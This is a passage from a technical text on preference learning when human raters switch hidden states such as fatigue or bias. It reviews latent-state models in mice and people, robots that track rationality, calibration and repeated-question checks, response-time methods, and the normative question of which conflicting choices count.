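A mistake on a harder pair would have been much weaker evidence that she was tired. If the gap had been 1 point, the learner would still have assigned a 70 percent probability to her being alert. Good choices are also weak evidence of alertness, because a tired rater still picks the better answer most of the time. After the mistake on the easy pair, she would need to get four similar pairs right in a row before the probability that she was alert reached 50 percent.

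*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) uses almost the same procedure to decide how much a self-driving car should trust its predictions of another driver. The system assigns probabilities to two values of β, updates them after each of the driver's actions, and then moves them slightly back towards 50:50. If it moved them a tenth of the way back each time, the calculation would be identical to one that assumes a 5 percent chance of switching at each step.

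A company analysing finished sessions can infer changes of mode more accurately than a car can, because it can also use the choices that came afterwards. A mistake was probably a slip if fifty good picks followed it, but probably the start of a tired spell if several more mistakes did.

The example assumes that the learner is given the gaps and both values of β. In practice it has to estimate them from the same choices, usually by *expectation-maximisation*. The learner starts with initial estimates of the reward function and the choice rules, and calculates how likely each mode was at each choice. It then refits the reward function and the rules, counting each choice towards a mode in proportion to that probability, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

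This procedure doesn't solve the problem for the company whose rater judged helpfulness in the morning and safety in the evening. The model can distinguish tiredness from indifference to safety only if the rater judges some pairs of the same kind in both modes.

Only β differs between the two modes, so this is a *changing-noise model*. Other latent-state models let each mode have its own lean or weights, so they can also represent changes in bias.

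### Mice that stop paying attention

The best evidence that such modes exist comes from mice. In laboratory tasks, animals sometimes get very easy questions wrong, and in rodent experiments these errors, called lapses, can make up 10 to 20 percent of all trials. The traditional explanation is that the animal has a fixed chance of ignoring the question and guessing on every trial. Christiano and colleagues made the same assumption about their contractors when they allowed for a 10 percent chance of a random answer. If this assumption is right, lapses should be spread evenly through a session.

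Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, found that mice use one strategy for a run of trials before switching to another. They analysed 37 mice, each with at least 3,000 trials. A striped pattern, faint or clear, appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to show which side it was on, earning water if it was correct. The model had several modes, each with its own weights for the pattern, a constant bias to one side, the mouse's previous choice, and the side where the previous pattern had appeared.

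With three modes, the model predicted new choices better than the traditional model for all 37 mice. In the "engaged" mode, the mice's choices depended mostly on the pattern. The other two modes were biased, one mostly towards the left and the other mostly towards the right. The median mouse spent 69 percent of its trials engaged. An engaged spell typically lasted 24 trials and a biased one 12 or 13. Under the traditional model, with a lapse rate of 20 percent, the average run of lapses would last 1.25 trials.

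One mouse that Ashwood and colleagues describe in detail got 80 percent of its answers right overall, but 90 percent when engaged and only 60 and 58 percent in the two biased modes. A mouse that was always moderately careful could have had the same overall score. Scattered lapses and long biased spells can produce the same accuracy at every level of difficulty, in which case only the order of the choices distinguishes them. A company that shuffles its labels before storing them, or doesn't keep their timestamps, loses this information.

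Ashwood and colleagues tested whether their three-mode model was merely dividing a gradual decline in a mouse's attention into separate modes. They fitted a second model in which the weights drifted a little from trial to trial, and the three-mode model predicted better for every mouse. This is good evidence for abrupt changes, though it rules out only one kind of gradual change. They chose three modes partly for convenience, as adding a fourth and fifth still improved the predictions slightly.

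Some support also comes from data that the model didn't use. Response times differed between engaged and biased spells in all 37 mice, and the most extreme times came from the biased spells. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports similar modes in mice doing other tasks, with arousal and movement as external indicators.

In a second experiment that Ashwood and colleagues reanalysed, mice judged how fast a light was flashing. These mice usually started a session in a biased mode and were unlikely to become engaged within the first 50 trials. The researchers looked for fatigue at the end of sessions and found no consistent pattern, perhaps because the sessions were too short. In the long surveys of people, changes were also clearer at the start than at the end.

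In the biased modes, the pattern had less influence on the mouse's choices, as in a scale change, but the mouse also favoured one side, as in a bias change. A changing-noise model, which varies only β, would capture the first effect and miss the second.

A biased mode can be a sensible response to the task. In *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making*, the pattern appeared mostly on one side for a stretch of trials, and the researchers let events in the task influence the chance of switching modes. They found two engaged and two disengaged modes. The mice tended to favour whichever side was usually correct in the current stretch. When a mouse can barely see the pattern, choosing the likelier side improves its chance of being correct. Ashwood and colleagues avoided this complication by using only the first 90 trials of each session,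 when both sides were equally likely.

### People who lean one way and then the other

Ashwood and colleagues also applied the model to 27 people, who watched two patterns of moving dots and judged whether the dots moved together more in the first or the second. For 24 of them, a model with two or three modes predicted choices better than the traditional model did. The improvement was modest. Each choice was on average less than one percent more likely under the two-mode model than under the traditional one, which made a typical test set of 500 trials about 90 times as likely.

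The people's modes differed from the mice's. People paid attention to the dots in both modes, but leaned towards answering "more" in one and "less" in the other. They switched modes a median of six times per session. The species did different tasks, so we can't tell whether people are steadier than mice.

Opposite leans are easy to mistake for noise. Suppose a rater with a β of 1 compares two answers, the first better by 1 point. With no lean, she would pick the first 73 percent of the time. If she spends half her time leaning towards whichever answer comes first, by 1 in log-odds, and the other half leaning equally far towards whichever comes second, she picks it 88 percent of the time in one mode and 50 percent in the other. The average is 69 percent, so a learner that pools her choices would infer a gap of 0.8 instead of 1. Her choices would look slightly careless, although she was as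 careful as ever and favoured different positions at different times.

These experiments have a great advantage over preference data because every trial has a right answer. The researchers know which choice would have earned the mouse water, so they can call one mode "engaged" and another "biased" without controversy. If a rater prefers long answers in one period and short ones in the next, a latent-state model could detect the two periods but couldn't be used to tell which contained the errors.

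### Robots that track β

A robot moving among people also needs to estimate, within seconds, how well it can predict them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for a small drone that shares a room with someone walking. The drone assumes the person is heading for a known place by the most direct route and follows the Boltzmann rule. It treats β as a hidden state that can change over time and keeps a probability distribution over about ten possible values. When she walks as expected, the drone's estimate of β rises and its predictions narrow. When she does something unexpected, the estimate falls, the predictions spread out, and the drone gives her more room. Between observations this distribution gradually flattens, so older steps count for less.

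Fisac and colleagues interpret β as "model confidence", meaning how well the robot's model explains what the person is doing now, rather than as the person's rationality. In one of their tests, people walked around a coffee spill. This was sensible, but the estimate of β fell because the drone's model did not include the spill.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, so the walkers could not react to it. They compared a drone that tracked β with one that fixed β at 10, which made it very sure of its predictions, and one that fixed β at 0.05, which made it very unsure. When people walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. With the coffee spill, the drone that tracked β usually kept further from the person than the other two, and it also arrived sooner. When people walked to a place that wasn't on the drone's list of goals,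 all three kept similar distances, but the one that tracked β was several seconds faster.

The reason for a fall in β hardly matters for avoiding collisions. A person who is distracted and a person who has seen a spill are both hard to predict, and the drone should keep away from both. The reason matters a great deal for learning what someone wants. Suppose a reward model cannot represent sarcasm, and a rater rejects every sarcastic answer. Her choices appear erratic under the model, so the estimate of her β falls whenever sarcastic answers come up. If the company gives less weight to labels with a low estimated β, it will discount the labels that could have shown what was missing. Fisac and colleagues suggest a better response, which is to treat a falling estimate as a sign that the other parts of the model need re-estimating.

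*Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tracks β and the person's goal together, for people whose goals change, such as shoppers in a grocery store. The robot keeps a belief over every combination of a goal and a value of β. The belief shifts to the milk if a shopper turns round and walks straight towards it, and to a low β if she wanders towards nothing in particular. In the terms used here, the robot can separate a taste change from a scale change because it has a short list of possible goals and assumes that people take direct routes. It will still infer a low β for a shopper who walks briskly to a place that isn't on the list.

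The main advance is speed. The system simulates thousands of possible paths at once on a graphics processor, so it can make 125 predictions a second for one person, about 300 times as fast as a plain version of the same method on an ordinary processor. In trials in a real room, the robot moved among up to five people. Lu and colleagues report some near misses, which they attribute to errors in tracking people's positions and to mismatches between the model and real behaviour. They also noticed that people adjusted their paths in response to the robot, which the model doesn't allow for. The system kept up with several people, but the trials included no comparison with a robot that held β fixed.

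### One reward, several planning depths

In the robot studies, engineers supply the possible goals in advance. Kim and colleagues use a two-stage method that also learns the reward function from behaviour. In their model, planning depth varies instead of β.

1. The system learns one reward function together with four simulated planners. In the crossing task, these add up the reward over the next 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps. In the highway task, they add it up over 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps, or about 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. At this stage all four planners count equally in every situation.
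2. The system freezes the reward and the planners. A small network then looks at each situation, such as the positions of nearby cars, and learns how much weight to give each planner so that the mixture best predicts what the person did.

The system therefore finishes learning the reward before it estimates when people change how far ahead they plan, so those estimates cannot correct the reward. Kim and colleagues found that training everything together predicted people's behaviour less well.

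Predictions improved over a standard method, as the first section reported, but not all of the improvement came from letting the depth change. The table shows how often each model's most likely action matched what the person did in episodes the researchers had set aside.

| Model | Crossing (52 people) | Highway (47 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method, full look-ahead | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
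| Mixture of depths, fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths, changing within the episode | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Keeping the mixture fixed for each episode still produced about two thirds of the gain over the standard method in the crossing task, and about half in the highway task. The rest of the gain is evidence that something about people's planning changes within an episode. On a finer measure, the probability the model assigned to each person's actions, a changing depth did better than the standard method for every participant in both tasks.

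A model can predict people's actions well without inferring what they want. The network in the last row of the table only copied people's actions, yet it predicted better than every model with a reward function. On the highway, people did nothing on 79.4 percent of the steps, so a model that always predicted "do nothing" would have matched the network.

The improvement is also weak evidence that the learned reward is right. For each person, Kim and colleagues compared their reward with the one from the standard method. The average correlation was about 0.75 in the crossing task and 0.86 on the highway, not much lower than the correlation between two runs of the same method. So the two methods found similar rewards, and the better predictions came mainly from the planners. If the standard reward was distorted, theirs may well be distorted in the same way. They don't treat their reward as the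 person's true reward, or expect it to hold in a different environment.

The simulated planners also received a hand-written bonus for reaching the other side of the road and penalties for collisions, on top of the learned reward. The training therefore supplied an important part of what one would want to learn from watching a person cross, which is how strongly she wants to avoid being hit by a car.

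The inferred depth also needs careful interpretation, because it only loosely matches what people mean by thinking ahead. Each planner adds up the reward for its set number of steps, then uses a learned estimate for everything later. If that estimate were perfect, all four planners would behave alike, so depth reflects how much a planner depends on an imperfect guess about the future. Near a car, the inferred depth shifted towards shorter planning in the crossing task but longer planning on the highway. Both could be true, since a pedestrian has to react and a driver has to find a gap. But on the highway, estimates of how much a given person's depth shifted near a car agreed only weakly between training runs.

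Kim and colleagues used questionnaires to look for independent support. Planning depth varied less in more anxious people (correlation −0.30), but this relationship was no longer statistically clear after controlling for task performance. More impulsive drivers changed their planning depth more when another car was close. The corresponding result for pedestrians was in the same direction but too weak to rely on. These results are mildly encouraging, but a direct test, such as putting the same people under time pressure, would be more convincing.

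### Several rewards, one way of planning

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, instead assume that the planner always follows the Boltzmann rule and looks far ahead, while the reward function can change at any step. At each step, a recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of everything so far, estimates how likely each of a small set of reward functions is to be in force. The system alternates between estimating these probabilities and refitting the reward functions, as in the two-mode example.

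The memory is the main novelty. An earlier method, hierarchical inverse Q-learning, also switches between rewards, but the chance of a switch depends only on the current reward. A rater would then be as likely to tire after her tenth pair as after her three hundredth. A later method, SWIRL, lets switching depend on the animal's position and lets the rewards depend on its last few positions, but the number of cases grows very quickly with the number of positions remembered. In a maze with 127 positions, remembering two gives 16,129 combinations. A recurrent network can instead learn how much of the past matters.

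Other methods model gradual change instead of sudden switches. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning treats the reward as a blend of goals whose proportions change smoothly. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes behaviour as a mixture of reusable patterns. Several patterns can be active at once, and their shares can change gradually. Gradual change may describe fatigue better than a switch does, although a model with sudden changes fitted the behaviour of Ashwood's mice better.

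Sheng and colleagues first tested their model in a simulation where they knew the correct answers. An agent on a five-by-five grid heads for one corner but keeps running into barriers. Each barrier it hits adds one to a hidden frustration counter. The agent's chance of giving up and heading for the opposite corner is 15 percent times the counter, up to 90 percent. After three barriers, for example, the chance is 45 percent. The counter returns to zero when the agent switches corners.

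The recurrent switching model predicted new behaviour best, and in the run that the paper displays, its estimate of the agent's goal followed the hidden counter closely. It was less successful at recovering the rewards. The researchers measured how far each method's estimates of value were from the truth:

| Method | Error for the original goal | Error for giving up |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent switching model | 2.40 | 5.60 |
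| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Best method with a single reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

Sheng and colleagues write that their model had the lowest error for both goals, but by their own figures a method that assumed a single unchanging reward had a lower error on the original goal. For the goal of giving up, their model had the lowest error of the three, but it was only about a sixth lower than the single-reward method's. Here too, the model that predicted best was not the best at recovering the agent's main goal.

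They then applied the model to the recorded movements of ten thirsty mice that had spent seven hours exploring a dark maze. Water was available at one spot, at most once every 90 seconds. The model was given three reward functions. After fitting, one led to the water, one led back to the entrance, and one, which the researchers call exploring, had no clear destination. The inferred switches coincided with visits to the water and to the entrance, at least when the researchers penalised frequent switching. The model gave the mice's moves a typical probability of 52 percent, compared with 48 percent for SWIRL.

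This comparison may make the new model look better than it is. As the paper describes it, the network that selects which reward is in force at each step takes the mouse's action at that step as an input. If one reward favours turning left and another favours turning right, the network can select the first whenever the mouse turns left, and the model then gives the left turn a high probability without having predicted it. This becomes easier with more rewards to select from, and the fit did improve with every reward the researchers added, up to six. They chose three partly because the maze had two obvious attractions and partly because the gains were smaller beyond three.

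It is also debatable whether the mice's wants changed. A mouse that has just drunk can't get more water for 90 seconds, so going elsewhere makes sense. A single reward function that took account of the time since the last drink might explain both the trip to the water and the trip home. The example of the hungry shopper raised the same question. Sheng and colleagues also applied the model to people operating a robot arm, and it divided their movements into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling. The operators presumably wanted the object in its new place the whole time, so the "rewards" for these phases are steps in a plan.

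### Shorter planning or different wants?

Kim and colleagues' method allows only one reward, so it can represent a change in behaviour only as a change in how far ahead a person plans, whereas the recurrent switching model allows only one planner and can represent it only as a change in what she wants. A good fit from either model is therefore not evidence that the other explanation is wrong.

Suppose a woman in a video game can take a coin worth 1 point on the next step or walk four steps to a coin worth 3. Her β is 1, and she doesn't mind the walk. She usually chooses the large coin with a probability of 88 percent, but during some periods this falls to 27 percent. She may be looking only two steps ahead during these periods, so her planning gives the large coin a value of 0. Or she may have stopped caring about large coins, so they are worth 0 to her. Both explanations give the same probability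 of 27 percent.

An assistant playing on her behalf should fetch the large coin if she was only being short-sighted, but leave it alone if her preferences have changed.

Moving the large coin to two steps away would show which explanation is right. If her planning is short, the coin is now close enough for her to consider, and she takes it 88 percent of the time, but if her wants have changed, she still takes it only 27 percent of the time. To distinguish the two explanations, a dataset therefore needs the same prizes at different distances within the same kind of spell. The mouse maze data lack this variation because the water was always in the same place.

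Experimenters could also try to change how a person or animal plans without changing what it wants, or the reverse. If planning depth rather than reward varies on the highway, a tighter deadline should reduce the inferred depth while the same reward continues to fit. If wants vary in the maze, mice that drank beforehand should spend less time under the "water" reward. These tests still assume that each intervention affects only planning or only wants, for example that a deadline leaves people's wants alone. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that choices can't confirm this assumption. It is reasonable for someone crossing a simulated road under a deadline, but less so for hunger, which may affect both planning and wants.

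A third approach is to change the surroundings. Kim and colleagues tested their model on unseen maps and traffic, but reused the planners they had already fitted. A harder test would keep only the learned reward, train new planners in a game with different rules, and compare their behaviour with what people do there. If the learned "reward" actually reflects a habit or a short planning horizon, it should fail when the route to the prize changes.

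A model could also allow both the reward and the planning depth to change. This would avoid deciding in advance which of them varies, and it would probably predict better than either existing model. But if the coins never moved, the model could not determine how much of a change in behaviour was due to the reward and how much to the planning depth.

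## Detecting the mode with repeated questions, calibration tasks and response times

Latent-state models infer the mode from choices collected for other purposes. A company that runs its own rating sessions can make this easier by adding questions that reveal the mode and by timing the answers. Both add to the cost of the sessions, so the company first needs to know what it would gain from identifying the mode correctly.

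### How much data detection saves

Suppose the rater whose β is 2 when alert and 0.2 when tired labels 200 pairs with a gap of 1, half in each mode. As before, one alert label carries as much information as about 42 tired ones. If the company knows which mode produced each label, the 200 labels are worth about 102 alert ones. If it knows only that half are tired, it can still correct the pooled rate, but the labels are worth about 39 alert ones, so perfect detection is as good as having 2.6 times as much data.

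A faulty detector can waste more than this. If it throws away 50 good alert labels, the company needs about 2,100 tired ones to replace them. Throwing away every tired label is also a mistake, because tired labels are more informative than alert ones on very one-sided pairs.

### Questions with known answers

A calibration task is a question whose right answer is known because the reward is known, so we can infer a person's current β from her errors. Ghosal and colleagues used such tasks.

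1. They gave the person a made-up reward function and asked her to act as though it were her own. Theirs assigned values to coloured squares. For a chatbot rater, it could be a rubric that awards a point for each correct fact and deducts one for each rude remark.
2. They asked five questions under that reward, and did the same for three more, which makes 20 answers.
3. They chose the β that made these answers most probable.
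4. They used that β while learning a reward they did not know.

For comparisons that all have the same gap $g$, the third step has a simple answer:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\frac{\text{right answers}}{\text{wrong answers}}$$

With a gap of 1, a rater who gets 18 of 20 right has an estimated β of 2.2, and one who gets 11 right has an estimated β of 0.2.

The fourth step assumes that β has not changed since calibration. If the company calibrates only at nine in the morning, it will treat the evening labels as if alert people had given them, which is the error it wanted to avoid. It has to repeat the calibration throughout the session, so each round must be short.

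Easy questions help with this. Twenty questions with a gap of 1 distinguish a β of 2 from a β of 0.2 about 96 percent of the time. Five questions with a gap of 3 do so about 94 percent of the time, if the company treats a single mistake as a sign of tiredness. An alert rater almost never gets such a question wrong, while a tired one misses about a third of them. (Much easier questions work less well, because a tired rater starts getting them right too.)

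The shorter answer should be the right one in half of these questions. A tired rater who is also reluctant to read would get about 29 percent right when the better answer is long and 89 percent when it is short. If we averaged the two results, her errors would look like noise.

These figures assume a tenfold fall in β, which is far larger than anything the laboratory studies found. If β fell by 30 percent, as it did for gains in Kirchler's hurried group, the company would need roughly 300 calibration questions in each mode to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. That is too many for one session, so the company would have to combine data from many raters or many days. It would then learn how evenings usually affect raters, but not whether a particular rater was tired on a particular evening.

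A β estimated on a made-up reward also may not carry over to a person's own values. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people can adopt a reward function they are given. In their study of seven people, they estimated β from four made-up rewards and tested it on a fifth made-up one. Applying a rubric may be easier than deciding what one thinks of an answer about grief or politics, and a rater who recognises a test may try harder.

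A learner may infer preferences poorly even when β carries over well. Ghosal and colleagues simulated extremely short-sighted people whose β was stable from one reward to another and whose behaviour closely fitted the Boltzmann rule. A learner using that rule still did worse than one that knew about the short-sightedness, because nearly all rewards fitted the behaviour equally well.

The company can tolerate an imperfect carry-over, because it mainly needs to know how much β changed. Suppose the rater is tired when she judges safety pairs, and her β on those pairs is 0.2, but she makes an effort on the calibration questions, which give 0.4. The company then infers half the true weight on safety, whereas without calibration it would have inferred a tenth.

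### Repeating, rewording and swapping

Repeated questions avoid made-up rewards, since the rater judges the same pair twice by her own values. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend several such checks. In their scheme, different answers to an identical question suggest that the rater has no real opinion, different answers to a reworded question suggest that she is making up her mind on the spot, and answers that depend on the order of presentation suggest that she is settling for whatever seems good enough.

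But noise alone can make a rater fail all three checks, so the company can learn little from the failure rates until it compares them. An alert rater repeats her choice 79 percent of the time on pairs with a gap of 1. If she judges a pair once when alert and again when tired, her choices match 54 percent of the time. A rewording is evidence of a frame effect only if it changes her answers more often than an exact repeat does over the same interval.

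A scale change can't push the match rate on a pair below 50 percent. If she picks the better answer with probability $p_1$ in one mode and $p_2$ in the other, the match rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

and both brackets are positive as long as β is. With the reluctance to read added, the match rate falls to 28 percent on pairs where the better answer is long, so noise can't be the explanation. On pairs where the better answer is short it is 76 percent. The average of the two is 52 percent, almost the same as for pure noise. The company therefore has to look at which way her choices changed, and an overall consistency score would hide this.

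Swapping the order of the answers separates β from one particular lean. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by $g$, and the rater leans towards whichever answer comes first by λ in log-odds. Then

$$\text{log-odds of A} = \begin{cases} \beta g + \lambda & \text{if A comes first} \\ \beta g - \lambda & \text{if A comes second} \end{cases}$$

The average of the two log-odds is βg, and half their difference is λ. If she picks the better answer 95 percent of the time when it comes first and 73 percent when it comes second, βg is 2 and λ is 1. If the rates in the evening are 77 and 31 percent, βg has fallen to 0.2 but λ is still 1. Her lean toward the first answer is therefore no stronger in the evening, even though she now picks the worse answer 69 percent of the time when it comes first.

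None of these checks can distinguish a change in bias from a change in taste. If she prefers short answers in the evening, regardless of wording or order, she may be reluctant to read or she may have come to like brevity. Asking again the next morning helps a little, because a return to her old choices would show that the change was temporary. But tastes can also change temporarily, as they do when people are hungry.

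The checks also miss a consistent misreading of the instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". She would pass every consistency check, so the company would have to ask her how she interprets the word. If she took it to mean "informative" in the morning and "comforting" in the evening, repeated pairs could reveal the switch.

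### A schedule for 200 pairs

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that checking everything would be expensive, and suggest repeating a small subset of items. They leave open how small it can be. One possible design for a session of 200 pairs, after some practice, divides it into four blocks of 50:

| In each block | Pairs | Use |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs, half on helpfulness and half on safety | 36 | Training the reward model |
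| Check pairs | 9 | Finding changes in the rater's own choices |
| Easy calibration pairs | 5 | Estimating β |

The rater sees the same nine check pairs in every block. In each block after the first, three are unchanged, three are reworded and three have their answers swapped, and the forms rotate so that every pair appears once in each form. The checks and calibration pairs take up 47 of the 200 places, or about a quarter of the session, though the repeated pairs still provide some information for training the reward model.

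The order within each block is random, so topic isn't correlated with time of day. Random ordering matters more than the checks because it keeps the inferred weights on helpfulness and safety in the right proportion to each other, even if the company never detects the tiredness. Varying which answer is longer and which comes first also takes no extra effort.

One session has only three exact repeats per block, too few to tell whether a rater's match rate is 79 percent or 54 percent. Over 20 sessions there are 60 per block, which gives a standard error of about 6 points and makes that 25-point difference easy to see. Raters may also remember a pair from an hour ago and repeat their answer to be consistent, which could inflate the match rate.

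### What a slow choice suggests

A person deciding between two answers tends to be quick when one is much better and slow when they are close. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*. Evidence for one answer or the other builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a barrier on one side, and the person then picks that answer. The *drift* $v$ is the average speed at which evidence builds up, which the model equates with the gap in value. The height of the barrier, $a$, is her caution. On average,

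$$P(\text{better answer}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-2av)}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β equal to $2a$, so the alert rater has a barrier of 1. Her choices are nearly the same for a gap of 3 as for a gap of 5, but her response times differ. If one unit of time in the model is ten seconds, she takes an average of 3.3 seconds for the smaller gap and 2 seconds for the larger one.

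The economists Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed in 2021 that response times can help recover which option a person prefers when her choices are noisy. Work on reward learning also uses response times to measure how strong the preference is. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips look alike, but a customer who hesitates before skipping probably came closer to buying.

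The paper's method codes each choice as +1 or −1 and divides the average choice by the average response time, which gives $v/a$. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices and response times, the method identified a person's favourite option more reliably than using choices alone. The benefit came mainly from pairs in which the person strongly preferred one option.

Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) presents a training objective in which small errors in the predicted response times have little effect on the learned reward. It outperformed training on choices alone in a test with a large set of AI-generated images, but the researchers simulated both the choices and the response times.

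Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, consider anonymous raters who want different things and give one label each. Choices alone don't reveal the raters' average reward function, however many raters there are, but choices and response times together do if everyone has the same barrier. The same would hold for one rater whose tastes changed during the day while her barrier stayed the same. On real choices between money now and money later, adding response times helped only slightly. The estimate's similarity to the target was 0.998 with response times and about 0.993 without them, where 1 means the two point in the same direction.

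Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, train a model that infers a new person's reward from a few of their labels, without retraining. This might also work for a person who has just changed mode. They prove that their model can fail when given only choices, but succeeds when also given response times. The failure is due to the very simple network in the proof, since ordinary logistic regression can recover the same kind of reward from choices alone, given enough varied pairs and a fixed β.

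### How a change of mode misleads the clock

In their basic form, all of these methods treat the barrier as fixed, but a change of mode may well move it. A tired rater could become careless and decide on less evidence (a lower barrier), or she could stay cautious but take in the answers less well (a weaker drift). The table compares these two cases for a pair with a true gap of 1. The last two columns give the gap that a learner infers if it assumes a barrier of 1.

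| Rater | Picks the better answer | Average time | Gap inferred from choices | Gap inferred from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 88% | 7.6 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| Careless (barrier halved) | 73% | 2.3 seconds | 0.5 | 2 |
| Slow (drift halved) | 73% | 9.2 seconds | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Adding response times reverses the error for the careless rater. The learner takes her speed as a sign of strong preferences, so if she rushed through the safety pairs, the learner would give safety twice its proper weight instead of half. Response times don't help with the slow rater.

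A learner can correct for carelessness if it has enough labels of the same kind from the same mode. It then knows both her accuracy $p$ and her average time, and can solve for the drift without assuming a barrier:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}}\cdot\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

This gives the correct gap of 1 for the careless rater. For the slow rater it still gives 0.5, because the formula cannot distinguish a weaker drift from a smaller gap. In the simulations in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, estimates based on this formula were less reliable than those based on the simple ratio. But each simulated person had a constant barrier, so the simple ratio needed no correction.

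Mixing modes can also bias the estimated barrier. Echenique and colleagues prove that if the barrier varies in ways the learner can't observe, their main estimator converges on the lowest barrier in the data. If a rater is careless for a tenth of the day, a learner with unlimited data would treat her as careless all day. They address this by grouping labels by something the company can observe, such as the type of task, and estimating a barrier for each group. Blocks of a session would be natural groups.

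*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. Its method compares response times only within a group, such as one rater or one session, and uses only their order. When each session is a group, a slower evening session doesn't matter, because the method never compares times across sessions. In synthetic tests, it matched the performance of standard training using 61 to 83 percent of the data. It would still misread a rater who alternated between hasty and careful answers within a group.

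They also tried it on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot comparisons by 227 people, but real response times were not a useful signal. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair worked much better, adding 3 points on a separate benchmark. One likely reason response times didn't help is that the raters also had to grade and justify their choices, so the recorded times covered much more than the decision. Reading may also take up most of the time when answers are long. This is the most relevant evidence here and it is discouraging, although one test doesn't show that response times are useless for chatbot data.

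For now, response times look more useful for detecting haste than for measuring values. A rater who chooses between two 500-word answers in four seconds has not read them, regardless of the drift rate the model estimates for her.

### Self-reports, sensors and choosing raters

The simplest way to find out whether an annotator is tired is to ask. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning*, a master's thesis by Mortágua, describes a system that could use such information. For each item, it ranks the available annotators by past accuracy, mood and fatigue, and assigns the item to the highest-ranked. Compared with using past accuracy alone, this reduced labelling errors and the trained model's uncertainty, with a smaller improvement in the model's accuracy.

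The annotators were simulated, and the simulation made mood and fatigue affect their work. A system that accounts for these effects should do better in that simulation, so the result doesn't show that real self-reports would help. The tasks, such as recognising digits and predicting who survived the Titanic, also had correct answers, whereas preference labels don't, so a company would first have to decide what counts as a rater's past accuracy.

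Choosing raters by their state can also make topic and mode correlated again, for example if the system sends the safety pairs to the freshest raters and the helpfulness pairs to tired ones. A learner that assumed a single β would then overweight safety. The company would have to balance the topics within each level of tiredness or estimate β separately for each level.

Sensors don't rely on a rater's own judgement of her state. An eye tracker could show whether she looked at both answers, which people under a one-second deadline often failed to do. But a sensor that measures alertness may miss a change in bias, as it would have in Venkatraman's study of sleep loss.

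Recording sleep, mood and gaze is a considerable intrusion on privacy, because the records reveal things about a rater's health that have nothing to do with chatbot answers, and she can hardly refuse if her employer wants them. She also has a reason to hide tiredness if reporting it means getting less work. A company could reduce both problems by asking raters about their state only at the end of each block, keeping the answers from whoever decides pay, and offering paid breaks. It already knows how long each rater has been working, which may be nearly as informative.

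### What each method costs

| Method | Detects | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration tasks | Large falls in β, and a lean towards short answers if the pairs are balanced | Changes that affect only her own values | 20 of 200 pairs in the schedule above |
| Exact repeats | Changes in her choices on the same pair | Whether a consistent change is bias or taste | One label per repeat |
| Rewordings | Effects of the frame | Leans unrelated to wording | One label each, plus writing and checking |
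| Swapped order | A lean towards the first or second answer, separately from β | Leans towards length or tone | Nothing for new pairs, one label per repeat |
| Response times | Haste | Slow fatigue, which looks like a small gap | Very little, if the software records them |
| Self-reports | Tiredness and moods she notices | States she overlooks or hides | A few seconds and some privacy |
| Eye tracking and other sensors | Where she looked, how alert she is | Why her choices changed | Equipment and a great deal of privacy |

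Once the topics and the order are random, calibration pairs and repeated questions are worth adding where the company suspects large changes. They also make latent-state models more trustworthy. Calibration pairs give the model some comparisons where the difference in value between the options is already known, so a run of mistakes on them is evidence that the rater has changed and can't be explained by a wrong guess about what she values.

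## Which choices should count when modes disagree

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's $1,000 deposit and then offers her $600 to settle. She wants to accept when she is calm and to take him to court when she is angry. An AI assistant that handles her letters has learned to recognise which mode she is in without error, but it still has to send one reply. It can't determine which of her two choices to act on without a normative assumption, even if it knows exactly when her mode changed.

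### Respecting every choice

Economists studied this problem before engineers did, because governments also have to act for people whose choices conflict. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes each choice situation by a set of options and an *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is a feature of the circumstances that may affect what a person picks, but that someone choosing for her should not treat as part of the options. Examples include when the choice is made, how the options are presented and which option is the default.

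An option $x$ is *unambiguously chosen over* $y$ if she never picks $y$ when $x$ is available:

$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d) \text{ for every } (X,d) \in G \text{ with } x, y \in X$$

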